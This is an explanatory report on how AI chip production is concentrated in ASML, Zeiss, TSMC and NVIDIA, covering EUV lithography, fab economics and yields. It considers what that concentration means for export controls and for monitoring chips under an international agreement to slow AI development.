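# The concentration of AI chip production in ASML, Zeiss, TSMC and NVIDIA, and what it means for export controls and an agreed slowdown

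## How an AI chip is made, and why few firms can make one

An AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Only a few companies can do the hardest steps in making one. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, using mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the processors and joins them to memory chips from three other companies. NVIDIA, in the United States, designs most of the chips that AI developers buy.

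In October 2022 the United States imposed extensive export controls on the chip industry to hold back China's AI development, and the Netherlands and Japan followed with their own in 2023, according to Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025). Researchers have also proposed using the concentration of chip production to help states cooperate. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) sketches an international agreement with a registry of advanced chips, a record of who holds each one, and random audits, so that states could check whether others were keeping to common rules on AI.

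### From design to server

Making NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, the generation that went into volume production in 2026, involves most of the key firms in AI chip production. NVIDIA's engineers lay out its transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, with specialised software that also simulates how the circuit will behave. American companies supply nearly all of that software. NVIDIA is "fabless", meaning that it has no chip factory, or "fab", of its own. TSMC manufactures the GPU as NVIDIA's "foundry", a company that makes chips to other firms' designs.

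TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon, and builds many copies of the chip on it layer by layer. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film and another coats it with resist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the resist from a mask, a plate that carries the design of that layer. Etching machines carve the pattern into the film, cleaning machines remove the debris, and the process repeats for the next layer.

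TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, to print the finest layers of a chip. Only ASML makes EUV machines. Coarser layers need only the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, for which the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon also sell machines. Each generation of the manufacturing process, called a node, is named in nanometres, though the number no longer measures any length on the chip. TSMC makes NVIDIA's Rubin generation of chips at 3 nm, according to press reports relayed by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm.

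When the last layer is finished, testers touch probes to every copy of the chip to find the defective ones. A saw then cuts the wafer into single chips, or dies. The share of dies that work is the yield. Working dies go on to packaging, where TSMC's CoWoS method sets them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin base that carries the wiring between them. The HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists processor wafers, CoWoS capacity and HBM as the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production, all of them in short supply since 2023. Other Taiwanese companies do some of the packaging and testing. NVIDIA counts SPIL, a packaging firm, and KYEC, a testing firm, among its partners for this generation.

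In the last stage, server assembly, the Taiwanese firms Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron mount the packaged chips on boards and the boards in racks. A liquid-cooled rack of Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, connects 72 GPUs to 36 ordinary processors. Server assembly is less concentrated than chip production. NVIDIA says more than 350 factories in 30 countries work on the Rubin systems, and a buyer who loses one server builder can turn to another.

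ASML is only the most famous of the companies that sell tools and materials to TSMC. The market shares below come from Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* and are based on industry data from about 2021.

| Tool or input | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Chip design software | US firms, 96% |
| Advanced masks | Japan 53%, United States 40%, Taiwan 7% |
| Resist-coating machines | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan), 96% |
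| Plasma deposition machines | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), 91% |
| Etching machines for conducting layers | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), 84%; Hitachi and Tokyo Electron (Japan), 16% |
| Etching machines for insulating layers | Tokyo Electron (Japan), 60%; Lam Research (US), 36% |
| Wafer bonding machines | EV Group (Austria), 83%; SUSS MicroTec (Germany), 13% |

A fab in any country therefore needs American and Japanese machines. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC also sells etching machines, which TSMC has used at 7 nm and 5 nm, though not for the finest features.

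A high market share doesn't by itself give anyone power over buyers. Japan had 88% of the market for wafer handlers, the machines that move wafers, but Lin notes that these are fairly simple and that several other countries, including China, already make them. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly, not just market leadership, to control a chokepoint. That seems right but incomplete, because the wafer handlers suggest that others must also be unable to learn the job soon. A chokepoint, then, is a step in production that few firms can perform and that others cannot quickly replace.

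### Why so few firms can do it

Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology, where each dual-use good under international export control has between 6 and 59.

One reason so few firms can make AI chips is the cost of entry. A leading fab costs 10 to 20 billion dollars, according to ICLE's *Why Chipmaking Defies Old Antitrust Rules*. ICLE is an American think tank that opposes antitrust action in this industry, so it has a reason to present concentration as natural. But the OECD working paper *Vulnerabilities in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* also lists high fixed production costs among the industry's structural features. The cost of building a fab is the same whether it runs full or half empty. If a fab costs 15 billion dollars, that comes to 7,500 dollars a wafer over two million wafers, and 30,000 over half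 a million. A newcomer with a quarter of the leader's orders therefore has a much higher cost per wafer, and only a few years to earn the money back before the best-paying customers move to the next node. A foundry eases the problem by pooling the orders of many designers, which is how TSMC, founded in 1987, could afford plants that few of its customers could have filled alone. But because each foundry needs so many orders, there is room for very few of them.

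Cost also falls with practice. A new process begins with many defects, and engineers find their causes by running wafers. A plant with a 40% yield pays twice as much for each working die as one with an 80% yield, even if everything else is equal. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimated the strength of this effect from what chip designers paid foundries between 2004 and 2019. In their model the cost of one more wafer depends on accumulated experience, H:

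cost = A × H^(−0.36)

H = 1 + own past output at this node + 0.18 × own past output at other nodes + 0.14 × other countries' past output at this node

A stands for everything else that affects cost, such as wages and the difficulty of the chip. Each doubling of H multiplies cost by 2^(−0.36), or about 0.78, so cost falls by about 22% (95% confidence interval: 16% to 28%).

The estimate relies on costs that Goldberg and colleagues inferred from prices, and their data exclude memory chips and end before the AI boom. It also depends heavily on what counts as experience. When they assumed that a producer learns only from its own output at the same node, the rate dropped to about 4.5%.

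The last term in H matters a good deal for export controls. A producer learns only about a seventh as much from a wafer made abroad as from one of its own, but the rest of the world often makes more than seven times as many, so latecomers can enter at lower cost than the pioneers did. A leader's head start in learning would therefore not keep rivals out forever. According to the paper, much of this knowledge probably travels through toolmakers and customers who work with several foundries, and these firms can also withhold it. A latecomer that loses those contacts has to learn mostly from its own production.

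These contacts are themselves a cause of concentration. Designers, foundries and toolmakers work out the details of a new process together, years before it earns any money, and each builds the next generation on what it learned with the others. Much of this knowledge exists only in the practice of people who have worked together for a long time. ICLE argues that money alone cannot buy such know-how, and the historical record supports this. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Taiwan's industry began with a public laboratory working with the American company RCA, and South Korea's three big electronics groups signed 22 technology alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985. China pursued similar policies for decades with much less success, which the same study attributes largely to poorer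 access to foreign partners.

The final obstacle is that buyers are reluctant to switch foundries. Engineers fit a design to one foundry's process, and moving it to another means redoing much of the work. The OECD paper *The chip landscape* finds limited scope for shifting production between fabs in general. A buyer who tries a new foundry also takes on some of the risk that the dies won't work. Contracts often guarantee a minimum yield; in one that Goldberg and colleagues cite, TSMC promised a customer at least 65% on the first 300 wafers. But replacement wafers don't make up for a missed product season, and for a company whose chips stay competitive for only a year or two, a lower price from an unproven supplier isn't worth the risk. A new foundry therefore gets few orders, and it can't raise its yield without them.

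### Denial and monitoring

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) argue that many economic networks come to run through a few hubs. Companies looking for efficiency connect to whoever already has the most connections, and returns grow with scale and experience, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic without anyone having to plan it. An older school of thought, which they associate with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected lopsided relations to even out over time, and held that coercion hurts both sides because trade makes countries depend on one another. Farrell and Newman argue instead that a state with authority over a hub gains a means of pressure that businesses built for other reasons. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as the condition in which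 an actor can exploit such a position to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

Such a state can use a hub for denial, which means stopping someone's supply, or for monitoring, which means observing where the supply goes. Farrell and Newman call these the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect. The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a central observer can see everyone else.

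Farrell and Newman's two main cases show that a state may be able to collect information through a hub without being able to cut others off from it. In finance, the hub is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which some 11,000 institutions send payment instructions. As long as its European allies agreed, the United States could both read SWIFT's data and have banks expelled. On the internet, American agencies could collect enormous amounts of information from companies on American soil, even over allied objections, but they had no legal means of ordering those companies to cut other countries off. Farrell and Newman conclude that a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and institutions that can give it orders, as well as a position in the network. Where several states share the hubs, they have to act together.

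Chips fit this theory imperfectly. A payment message goes through SWIFT every time a bank sends money, so expulsion takes effect at once and the record keeps growing. A chip goes through TSMC only once, when it is made, so cutting a country off from TSMC stops it from adding chips but takes away none of those it has. Monitoring at TSMC likewise records where a chip began, not who bought it second-hand or what it now computes. The monitoring that Farrell and Newman documented was also mostly done without its targets' consent, and sometimes without their knowledge. A treaty would need records that the monitored side accepts and the other side believes, and their cases offer little evidence on whether states can arrange that.

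Farrell and Newman foresaw that if a country often used its control of a hub against others, they would have a reason to build around it or find hubs of their own. In 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American suppliers, and Farrell and Newman report that this appears to have pushed Beijing into a major rethink of its dependence on foreign chips. *The Weaponized World Economy* later described how the United States had to reckon with rivals who also held chokepoints.

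Whether a given chokepoint is useful for denial, for monitoring, for both or for neither depends on the answers to four questions:

- How long would a replacement take? Market share is weak evidence here, as the wafer handlers show. How long the present supplier needed, and how far a well-funded rival has come since, tell more.
- How soon does a cut reach the next step? A fab that can buy no new lithography machines goes on running the ones it has. Stocks between the steps add further delay. At the end of September 2025, according to Epoch AI, some of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips had left the fab but still awaited packaging and memory. Had wafer production stopped that day, those chips could still have reached customers; a stop in packaging would have held them up.
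- Which governments must agree? A Dutch company, a German one and a Taiwanese one answer to three governments, and South Korea's has a say over most of the memory. Any of them can refuse, or want something in return.
- How visible are the goods? An EUV machine is about the size of a bus, and few companies can use one. A single AI chip fits in hand luggage, and design software can cross a border as a file. Denial needs enough visibility to catch smuggling. Monitoring needs more, because a side that has agreed to limits will want to know about the chips nobody declared.

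## ASML and Zeiss: the only makers of EUV machines and their mirrors

ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, using mirrors from Carl Zeiss SMT, the part of the Zeiss group that serves the chip industry. Each machine weighs nearly 200 tons and now sells for more than 200 million euros. The idea behind EUV is about forty years old, and Nikon and Canon led the lithography market when the work began. ASML became the only maker partly because the machine loses almost all the light it produces, and only excellent mirrors keep that loss low enough for it to be usable. Licences, money from customers and two decades of engineering also contributed.

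### Why the wavelength matters

ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives the usual formula for the smallest structure that a lithography machine can print, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of that structure, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics gather and focus light. The factor k1 covers everything else engineers can improve in the process, and they can't reduce it below 0.25 in a single exposure.

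The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. At a k1 of 0.27, they print structures of about 39 nm. An EUV machine has a much lower NA, 0.33, but its wavelength is fourteen times shorter, so at a k1 of 0.32 it reaches 13 nm. ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, have an NA of 0.55 and reach 8 nm. In practice, electrons that EUV light knocks loose in the resist blur the pattern somewhat.

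A chipmaker without EUV can still print below 39 nm by multipatterning, or printing one layer in several exposures. Each exposure needs its own mask, adds process steps, and must line up almost perfectly with the one before. EUV usually prints the same layer in one exposure. A country that can't buy EUV machines therefore faces higher costs and lower yields well before it reaches an absolute limit on what it can print.

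### From a drop of tin to a printed wafer

Neither lamps nor lasers can produce enough 13.5 nm light directly. An EUV machine gets it by blowing up droplets of tin, a method whose development ASML's *Our business strategy* describes. The whole sequence runs as follows:

1. A nozzle shoots droplets of molten tin through a near vacuum. Current commercial machines use 60,000 droplets a second.
2. One laser pulse flattens the droplet. A stronger one turns it into plasma about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun.
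3. The tin atoms in the plasma have lost many of their electrons, and in this state they give off light near 13.5 nm. A curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light and sends it on. Hydrogen gas slows the flying tin and helps to remove what lands on the collector.
4. Four mirrors shape the beam and direct it onto the mask. The mask is also a mirror, with an absorbing layer wherever the pattern should stay dark.
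5. Six more mirrors shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer, where it changes the resist. The machine scans mask and wafer in step until it has filled a field of 26 by 33 mm, then moves the wafer along and prints the next field.

EUV light has to travel through a vacuum with only a little hydrogen in it, because air absorbs it. Glass absorbs it too, so lenses won't work. An ordinary polished mirror would reflect almost none of the light that hits it head-on.

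Zeiss coats each mirror with more than 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Every boundary between two layers reflects a little light. A pair of layers is about 7 nm thick, roughly half a wavelength, so the faint reflections come back in step and add up. Where the layers are slightly too thick or too thin, the reflections fall out of step and the mirror reflects less light. A bump in the mirror's surface sends light to the wrong place on the wafer, so Zeiss maps the imperfections and removes them with a beam of ions, down to individual molecules.

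### Two per cent of the light

Between the collector and the wafer, the light bounces eleven times, off four mirrors, the mask and six more mirrors. If every surface reflects the same share R of the light, R^11 of it reaches the wafer.

| Reflectivity of each surface | Light left after 11 reflections | Compared with 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (about the theoretical limit) | 4.2% | 2.1 times as much |
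| 70% | 2.0% | the same |
| 69% | 1.7% | 0.85 times as much |
| 65% | 0.9% | 0.44 times as much |
| 60% | 0.4% | 0.18 times as much |

Real mirrors reflect about 70% of the light. This fits engineers' reports that about 2% of the light reaches the wafer in working machines. Some technical tables put the loss at each mirror nearer 40%, but then only 0.4% would arrive. At 2%, a 250-watt light source delivers about 5 watts to the wafer. This loss is one reason EUV machines use so much electricity. A model that ASML measured in 2020 drew 1.3 megawatts, ten times as much as a DUV machine.

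Because the loss repeats eleven times, a small difference in reflectivity greatly changes how much light the machine delivers. If another company made mirrors that reflected 65% of the light, compared with 70% for Zeiss's, its machine would deliver less than half as much. The resist needs a fixed dose, so each exposure would take 2.3 times as long. Output would fall by a slightly smaller factor, since a machine also spends time moving and aligning wafers.

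A rival could make up for poorer mirrors with a light source 2.3 times as strong, but ASML's experience suggests that this would be hard. ASML reached 250 watts in 2018 and had a 500-watt prototype by 2022, so doubling the power took about four years. A stronger source would also heat the mirrors more, which would change their shape.

The calculation applies more to commercial rivals than to governments. A foundry that prints half as many wafers per machine can't match TSMC's prices, but a state that wants advanced chips at almost any cost might accept a slow machine and build several.

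### How ASML came to be the only maker

Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, showed the first EUV images to a sceptical audience at a conference in 1986. Bell Labs in the United States published a demonstration in 1991. In the following years, three American national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia, worked through the basic physics with public money. The EUV LLC, a consortium of companies that included Intel, joined them, and lithography firms needed a licence to use the results.

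Nikon, Canon, ASML and an American company, Silicon Valley Group, all tried to get a licence to use the American research. ASML joined the consortium in 1999. In return it promised to set up a research centre in the United States and to buy 55% of the components for machines sold there from American suppliers. Nikon and Canon got no access. Silicon Valley Group also had a licence, but ASML bought it in 2001 and became the only lithography company that could use the research.

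The licence gave ASML a start, but it probably doesn't explain on its own why ASML became the only maker of EUV machines. Japan ran its own EUV programmes in the same period, and Nikon and Canon could have carried on without American help. They gave up when nobody knew how to make enough EUV light reliably, while ASML kept spending on EUV.

ASML could afford to develop EUV partly because its older machines sold so well. It became the largest lithography company in 2002 and had two thirds of the market by the end of the decade. Its research budget rose from just under 500 million dollars in 2010 to 1 billion in 2015. In 2012 it asked its three largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, to share the risk, and together they took 23% of the company. Intel alone invested 4.1 billion dollars for a 15% stake. TSMC, which wanted EUV machines for its own factories, helped ASML find the faults in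 early ones. In 2013 ASML completed its purchase of Cymer, an American maker of light sources, for about 2.5 billion dollars.

The light source held up the development of EUV machines. A research machine from 2006 took 23 hours to print one wafer. In 2010 ASML released what it counts as its first prototype, whose one-watt source was enough for customers to experiment with but far too weak for production. ASML's engineers found that flattening the droplets before turning them into plasma produced more light, and they worked out how to keep the plasma from disturbing the laser. Power rose to 10 watts, then 50, then 100. In 2018 it reached 250 watts, enough to print 125 wafers an hour, and ASML shipped its first system for high-volume manufacturing. Chips made with EUV reached the market in quantity in 2019.

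These dates give a rough idea of how long a replacement might take. ASML took about twelve years to get from its research machines to volume production, and 21 years from its first EUV studies in 1997. A newcomer could be quicker, because it would already know which kind of light source works, whereas ASML had to compare several. It could also be slower, because ASML had an experienced mirror maker, a light-source company it could buy, and three rich customers willing to help debug its machines.

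Customers of that kind may be the hardest part to copy. TSMC has little reason to spend years on a second-rate machine while it can buy a good one. Chinese chipmakers do, because export controls keep them from buying EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen.

### Why ASML and Zeiss need each other

ASML has relied on outside suppliers since Philips and another Dutch company, ASM International, founded it in 1984. It lacked the money and staff to make everything itself, so its engineers divided the machine into modules and bought many of them from other companies. Its first truly competitive product, the PAS 2500 of 1986, had a standard Zeiss lens. Today Zeiss is the sole supplier of ASML's main optical parts: the lenses in its DUV machines, and the mirrors, illuminators and collectors in its EUV machines.

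In 2016 ASML agreed to pay one billion euros for 24.9% of Carl Zeiss SMT. The two companies were starting work on the optics for High-NA, and ASML also promised money for Zeiss's research and equipment. The other 75.1% stayed with the parent company, Carl Zeiss AG, which belongs to a foundation. A shareholder in a German company can normally block changes to its articles with a quarter of the votes, and ASML's stake is just below that. ASML shares in Zeiss SMT's profits and has helped pay for its expansion, but it doesn't control the firm the way it controls Cymer. The Dutch government gets no authority over Zeiss through ASML.

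ASML couldn't easily find another mirror maker. A new supplier would need to learn to polish, coat and measure mirrors of this quality, and by the arithmetic above, its mirrors could be only very slightly worse than Zeiss's. It would also have to catch up while Zeiss's optics kept improving. ASML describes almost ten years of work on High-NA, including improved optics developed with Zeiss, before the first machine met its full specification at a customer's site in 2025.

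Zeiss depends just as heavily on ASML. Its EUV mirrors fit only ASML's machines. To build its own machines, Zeiss would need a light source, stages that move mask and wafer in step, control software, and a service organisation in every country with advanced fabs. ASML spent 4.7 billion euros on research and development in 2025 to keep these up to date.

Because ASML and Zeiss depend on each other, stopping either company stops the production of new EUV machines. The Netherlands can stop ASML in Veldhoven, and Germany can stop Zeiss. The United States can also block production through Cymer and other American suppliers. If any of the three governments refused to allow deliveries, the other two could not keep them going.

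The arrangement might also help with monitoring. Every new machine needs one set of mirrors, so an inspector could compare the number of sets that leave Zeiss with the number of machines that leave ASML. Apart from spares and repairs, the two numbers should match, and a company that wanted to hide a machine would have to falsify records in two countries.

### How many machines, at what price

Press reports often put ASML's output at about 70 EUV machines a year, which is close to the company's own figures. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 machines of the standard type, which it calls low-NA. It also makes high-NA machines, but still only a few, and booked revenue for four in 2025. It plans to build 30% more low-NA machines in 2027, or about 85, and in July it was looking into a further 30% increase for 2028, to about 110.

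By October, ASML no longer expected to meet demand in full in either 2027 or 2028, even with the planned increases, and was studying an increase beyond the second 30% (Jacob, 2026, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*). Its advanced machines take more than a year to arrive after they are ordered, and some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) lists 17 EUV machines sold for 4.1 billion euros between July and September 2026, an average of about 240 million euros each. That is well above the 180 million dollars that older descriptions give. A High-NA machine costs about 400 million dollars. It prints finer lines, but each exposure covers only 26 by 16.5 mm, half the usual field. Many AI processors have dies larger than that, which need two exposures that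 join exactly.

EUV has become ASML's largest product group. The newsletter chippub puts EUV sales at 11.6 billion euros in 2025, or 48% of ASML's machine sales, up from 38% the year before. ASML's total sales that year were 32.7 billion euros, and it expects 44 to 45 billion in 2026. At the end of 2025 it had unfilled orders worth 38.8 billion euros, more than its total sales for the year.

Two other figures often appear in accounts of the EUV machine: ASML's 5,100 suppliers and a claimed 100,000-plus parts per machine. The supplier figure is correct for 2025, but it covers the whole company, so any one EUV machine must involve fewer. The parts figure is plausible, but ASML's published figure is for over 100,000 actuators and sensors that send data from its lithography systems, and ASML does not make clear whether one machine has that many.

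How much production one machine adds depends on how many layers of a chip need EUV:

wafers per month = exposures per hour × hours in use / EUV layers per chip

ASML's current low-NA model can make 220 exposures an hour. Running for 30 days without a break, it would make 158,400, enough for 7,920 wafers of a chip with 20 EUV layers. Real machines make far fewer. Between 2019 and 2022, when EUV was newer and slower, they seem to have averaged at most about 1,000 exposures a day, enough for 1,500 such wafers a month. Because the two results differ so much, a count of machines gives only a rough idea of how many chips a country can make.

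### What keeps ASML from building faster

The time it takes to build factories, not a lack of money, limits how fast ASML can expand in the short run. Its gross margin reached a record 57.5% in the third quarter of 2026, and its customers are asking for more machines than it can build. ASML broke ground on a large expansion in Eindhoven in September 2026, but CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that the first phase won't be complete until 2029.

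Until then, ASML has to get more out of its existing clean rooms. Its output is roughly the number of assembly places divided by the time each machine occupies one. To build 30% more machines in the same number of places, ASML would have to cut that time by 23%. Jacob reports that ASML is working on this. It already ships machines early to some customers and does part of the final testing at their fabs, which frees space in Veldhoven sooner.

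Extra space and faster assembly only help if the parts arrive. About 80% of the value of ASML's materials comes from other companies, and ASML lists its dependence on a few suppliers of key components, with no second source, among its main risks. To build 30% more machines, ASML needs 30% more sets of mirrors from Zeiss and 30% more of every other part it can't get elsewhere, so the slowest of these suppliers limits how fast it can expand. Some of them are small specialists, such as the coatings supplier Sindlhauser.

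Trained people are scarce too. ASML writes that it usually can't hire engineers with the right expertise from other industries, and that newcomers take longer to learn the job as the machines become more complex. Its suppliers have the same difficulty. When demand is high, production also competes with research for resources, so building more machines now may delay the next model of machine.

ASML and its suppliers also fear building too much. Chipmakers' spending has always gone up and down, and ASML cut about 1,000 jobs in the slump of late 2008. A supplier that builds a factory for the AI boom may be left with a factory it doesn't need if the boom ends. Long-term orders reduce this risk, and ASML expanded its plans between July and October 2026 as customers made commitments further ahead. But small suppliers need the same assurance, and many of them have weaker finances than ASML.

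If ASML needs years to add capacity even with full order books and the support of all its suppliers, a newcomer with a working EUV machine would need longer still to match its output. Estimates of when a rival might catch up should therefore allow time both to build the first machine and to reach production of 65 a year.

### Machines already in the fabs

ASML can also increase wafer output by selling upgrades for machines that customers already own. Its previous low-NA model made 160 exposures an hour, and the current one makes 220, about 37% more. Upgrading a hundred older machines from 160 to 220 an hour adds as much capacity as building 37 or 38 more of them, and needs no new assembly space in Veldhoven. Tom's Hardware attributes much of ASML's record margin in the third quarter to such upgrades. In 2025 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, with 100,000 droplets a second, that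 would raise output further, but a commercial version is still some time away.

A ban on new ASML machines would still let chip production capacity grow if it allowed upgrades. It would also leave every existing machine running, and about 95% of the lithography systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

However, these machines need maintenance, and EUV machines need more than most. Tin gradually dulls the collector, a costly mirror that operators of earlier machines had to replace about once a year. ASML keeps engineers near its customers' fabs to repair faults and plan maintenance around the clock, and they solve about 95% of problems locally. ASML says its newer systems still depend heavily on human experts, even as software takes over more of the diagnosis. A fab that lost this support could keep its machines running for a while with its own technicians and some spare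 parts. But the machines would probably print fewer good wafers as parts wore out, and only Zeiss could supply new mirrors.

By servicing its EUV machines, ASML also learns where they are and how well they run. Most of them are in the fabs of a handful of companies, chiefly TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel, and ASML's two largest customers accounted for 38% of its sales in 2025. Moving a machine of nearly 200 tons to another site and getting it working again would be difficult without ASML's help. Service engineers can tell that a machine is exposing wafers, but the owner decides which chips are on them, and customers treat the details of their production as secret. An agreement that relied on ASML's records would need either the fabs' consent to share them or a law that required it.

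## TSMC: why one company makes almost all advanced processors

TSMC makes about nine in ten of the world's most advanced processors, even though Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines. Besides the machines, a chipmaker needs enough orders to keep them running and enough practice to get working chips out of them, and TSMC has far more of both than anyone else.

### What the 90% refers to

Epoch AI, citing industry analysts, puts TSMC's share of fabrication at 3 to 5 nm at about 90% in 2025. Epoch notes that the analysts may also have counted 7 nm, so it models TSMC's share at 5 nm and below as between 85% and 95%. Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, from December 2026, says TSMC makes more than 90% of leading-edge chips but doesn't define the leading edge.

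Two other figures often appear alongside this one but measure different things. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group calculated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity below 10 nm in 2019, counting all companies' plants there. TrendForce put TSMC's share of all foundry revenue, including revenue from old and simple chips, at about 70% in mid-2025.

Epoch AI's estimates add up to about 3.4 million TSMC wafers at 3 to 5 nm in 2025. If TSMC's share was between 85% and 95%, all other chipmakers together made between 180,000 and 610,000 of these wafers.

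### How the competition thinned out

Samsung and Intel, unlike TSMC, sell chips of their own, so a chip designer that orders from them may be giving its plans to a competitor. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that orders depend on technology, manufacturing and customer trust. Wei has a commercial interest in saying this, but the conflict of interest at Samsung and Intel is real.

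Most other foundries stopped developing the most advanced nodes as each one became more expensive. GlobalFoundries, which had taken over AMD's factories, abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018, and AMD moved its best processors to TSMC. UMC, an older Taiwanese foundry, gave up on the newest nodes at about the same time. Intel had planned its 10 nm process for 2016 but reached high volume only in 2019. Samsung kept developing new nodes but lost Apple's orders, and TSMC has been the only maker of Apple's phone processors since 2016. NVIDIA had Samsung make its gaming GPUs in 2020, then went back to TSMC for the next generation.

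Apple's orders were especially useful because phone chips are small and sell in huge numbers, so TSMC got a lot of practice on each new node before it had to make larger chips. AI chips still depend on this wider business. According to Epoch AI, they used only about 12% of the wafers at 3 to 5 nm in 2025.

### What a half-empty fab costs

TSMC is considering a fab in Brazos County, Texas, that would cost $22.6 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). Its capacity isn't public, so we assume 30,000 wafers a month, a plausible size for one fab on a larger site.

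Chipmakers spread the cost of a machine over its useful life as depreciation. An analyst on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) said that some 3 nm equipment from late 2022 would be fully depreciated by 2027, which implies a useful life of about five years. In five years at full use, the Texas fab would make 1.8 million wafers. Depreciation would then be about 12,600 dollars per wafer, rising to 25,100 dollars if the fab ran at half use. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges about 20,000 dollars for a 3 nm wafer. At that price, a fab at half use would lose money on every wafer even before paying for wages, electricity or chemicals.

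This overstates the cost somewhat, since buildings last longer than five years.

### Why defects hurt AI chips most

Yield makes the gap wider. If defects fall at random on a wafer, a common approximation for the share of dies that escape them is:

Y = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. A phone processor covers about 1 cm² and a large AI processor about 8 cm². With 0.1 defects per cm², 90% of the phone dies work but only 45% of the AI dies do. With 0.2, the figures are 82% and 20%. Doubling the defects therefore reduces the number of working phone chips by about a tenth and the number of working AI chips by more than half.

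In practice designers build in spare circuits and sell dies with a few faulty parts switched off, so real yields on AI chips are higher than the formula gives. Leaving that aside, a wafer with room for 60 AI dies gives the following costs at the Texas fab:

| Use of the fab | Defects per cm² | Working dies per wafer | Depreciation per working die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.1 | 27 | $470 |
| Half | 0.1 | 27 | $930 |
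| Full | 0.2 | 12 | $1,040 |
| Half | 0.2 | 12 | $2,070 |

A follower with half the orders and twice the defects pays about 4.5 times as much per working die. NVIDIA could afford the extra $1,600, which is small next to the tens of thousands of dollars an AI chip sells for, so cost per die can't be the whole reason AI designers stay with TSMC. When wafers are scarce, the number of working dies per wafer matters more, because getting 12 chips from a wafer instead of 27 means less than half the sales.

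The cost affects the follower much more, because it can't charge customers for the empty half of its fab and may have to undercut TSMC to win them.

### Why the follower falls further behind

The learning formula of Goldberg and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much TSMC's experience lowers its costs relative to its rivals'. Suppose TSMC has made nine wafers at a node for every one made by its rivals combined. If the rivals were a single producer that also learned a little from TSMC's output, they would have about a quarter of TSMC's effective experience, and their next wafer would cost about 65% more than TSMC's. If producers learn only from their own wafers, at the much slower rate the study finds under that assumption, the cost gap is about 16%. Each rival has made only part of the combined output, so its own gap would be larger.

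TSMC also has an advantage because it can use income from old nodes to pay for new ones, which take years to become as profitable as the rest of its business. It began making 3 nm chips in volume in late 2022 and, even with full fabs and plenty of customers, expected their gross margin to reach the company's average only in the second half of 2026, almost four years later. TSMC says margins are generally very high once the machines are fully depreciated. It also converts 5 nm machines to make 3 nm chips.

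A foundry that loses orders at one node has less money and less practice when it starts on the next. It also has to start early. Wei estimated that it takes five to seven years to develop A14, the node after 2 nm, build the capacity and reach high volume.

### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus in 2026

TSMC's rivals survive because they have income besides their foundry revenue. Samsung's memory business is booming, and in October 2026 the company forecast a rise of more than 780% in quarterly operating profit, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Samsung also has a large foundry customer in Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion contract in 2025 for chips from Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas.

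Samsung's weakness is yield. It publishes no figures, but Korean press reports during 2025 put the yield of its 2 nm process between 30% and 60%, mostly for phone chips. By the formula above, a process that yields 60% on a 1 cm² die would yield less than 2% on an 8 cm² die with no spare circuits. This is a crude extrapolation from uncertain numbers, but it suggests why a foundry can be good enough for phone chips well before it is good enough for AI processors.

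Intel put 18A, its most advanced process, into mass production in Arizona in autumn 2025, as SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment* noted. Intel's own processors were the first to use it, and the company said at the time that yields were good enough to supply them but not yet to earn the margin it wanted. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025. Intel's packaging may attract outside customers sooner than its wafers do. When analysts asked Wei about it in July, he welcomed the competition because a packaging shortage was limiting how many wafers TSMC's customers could use.

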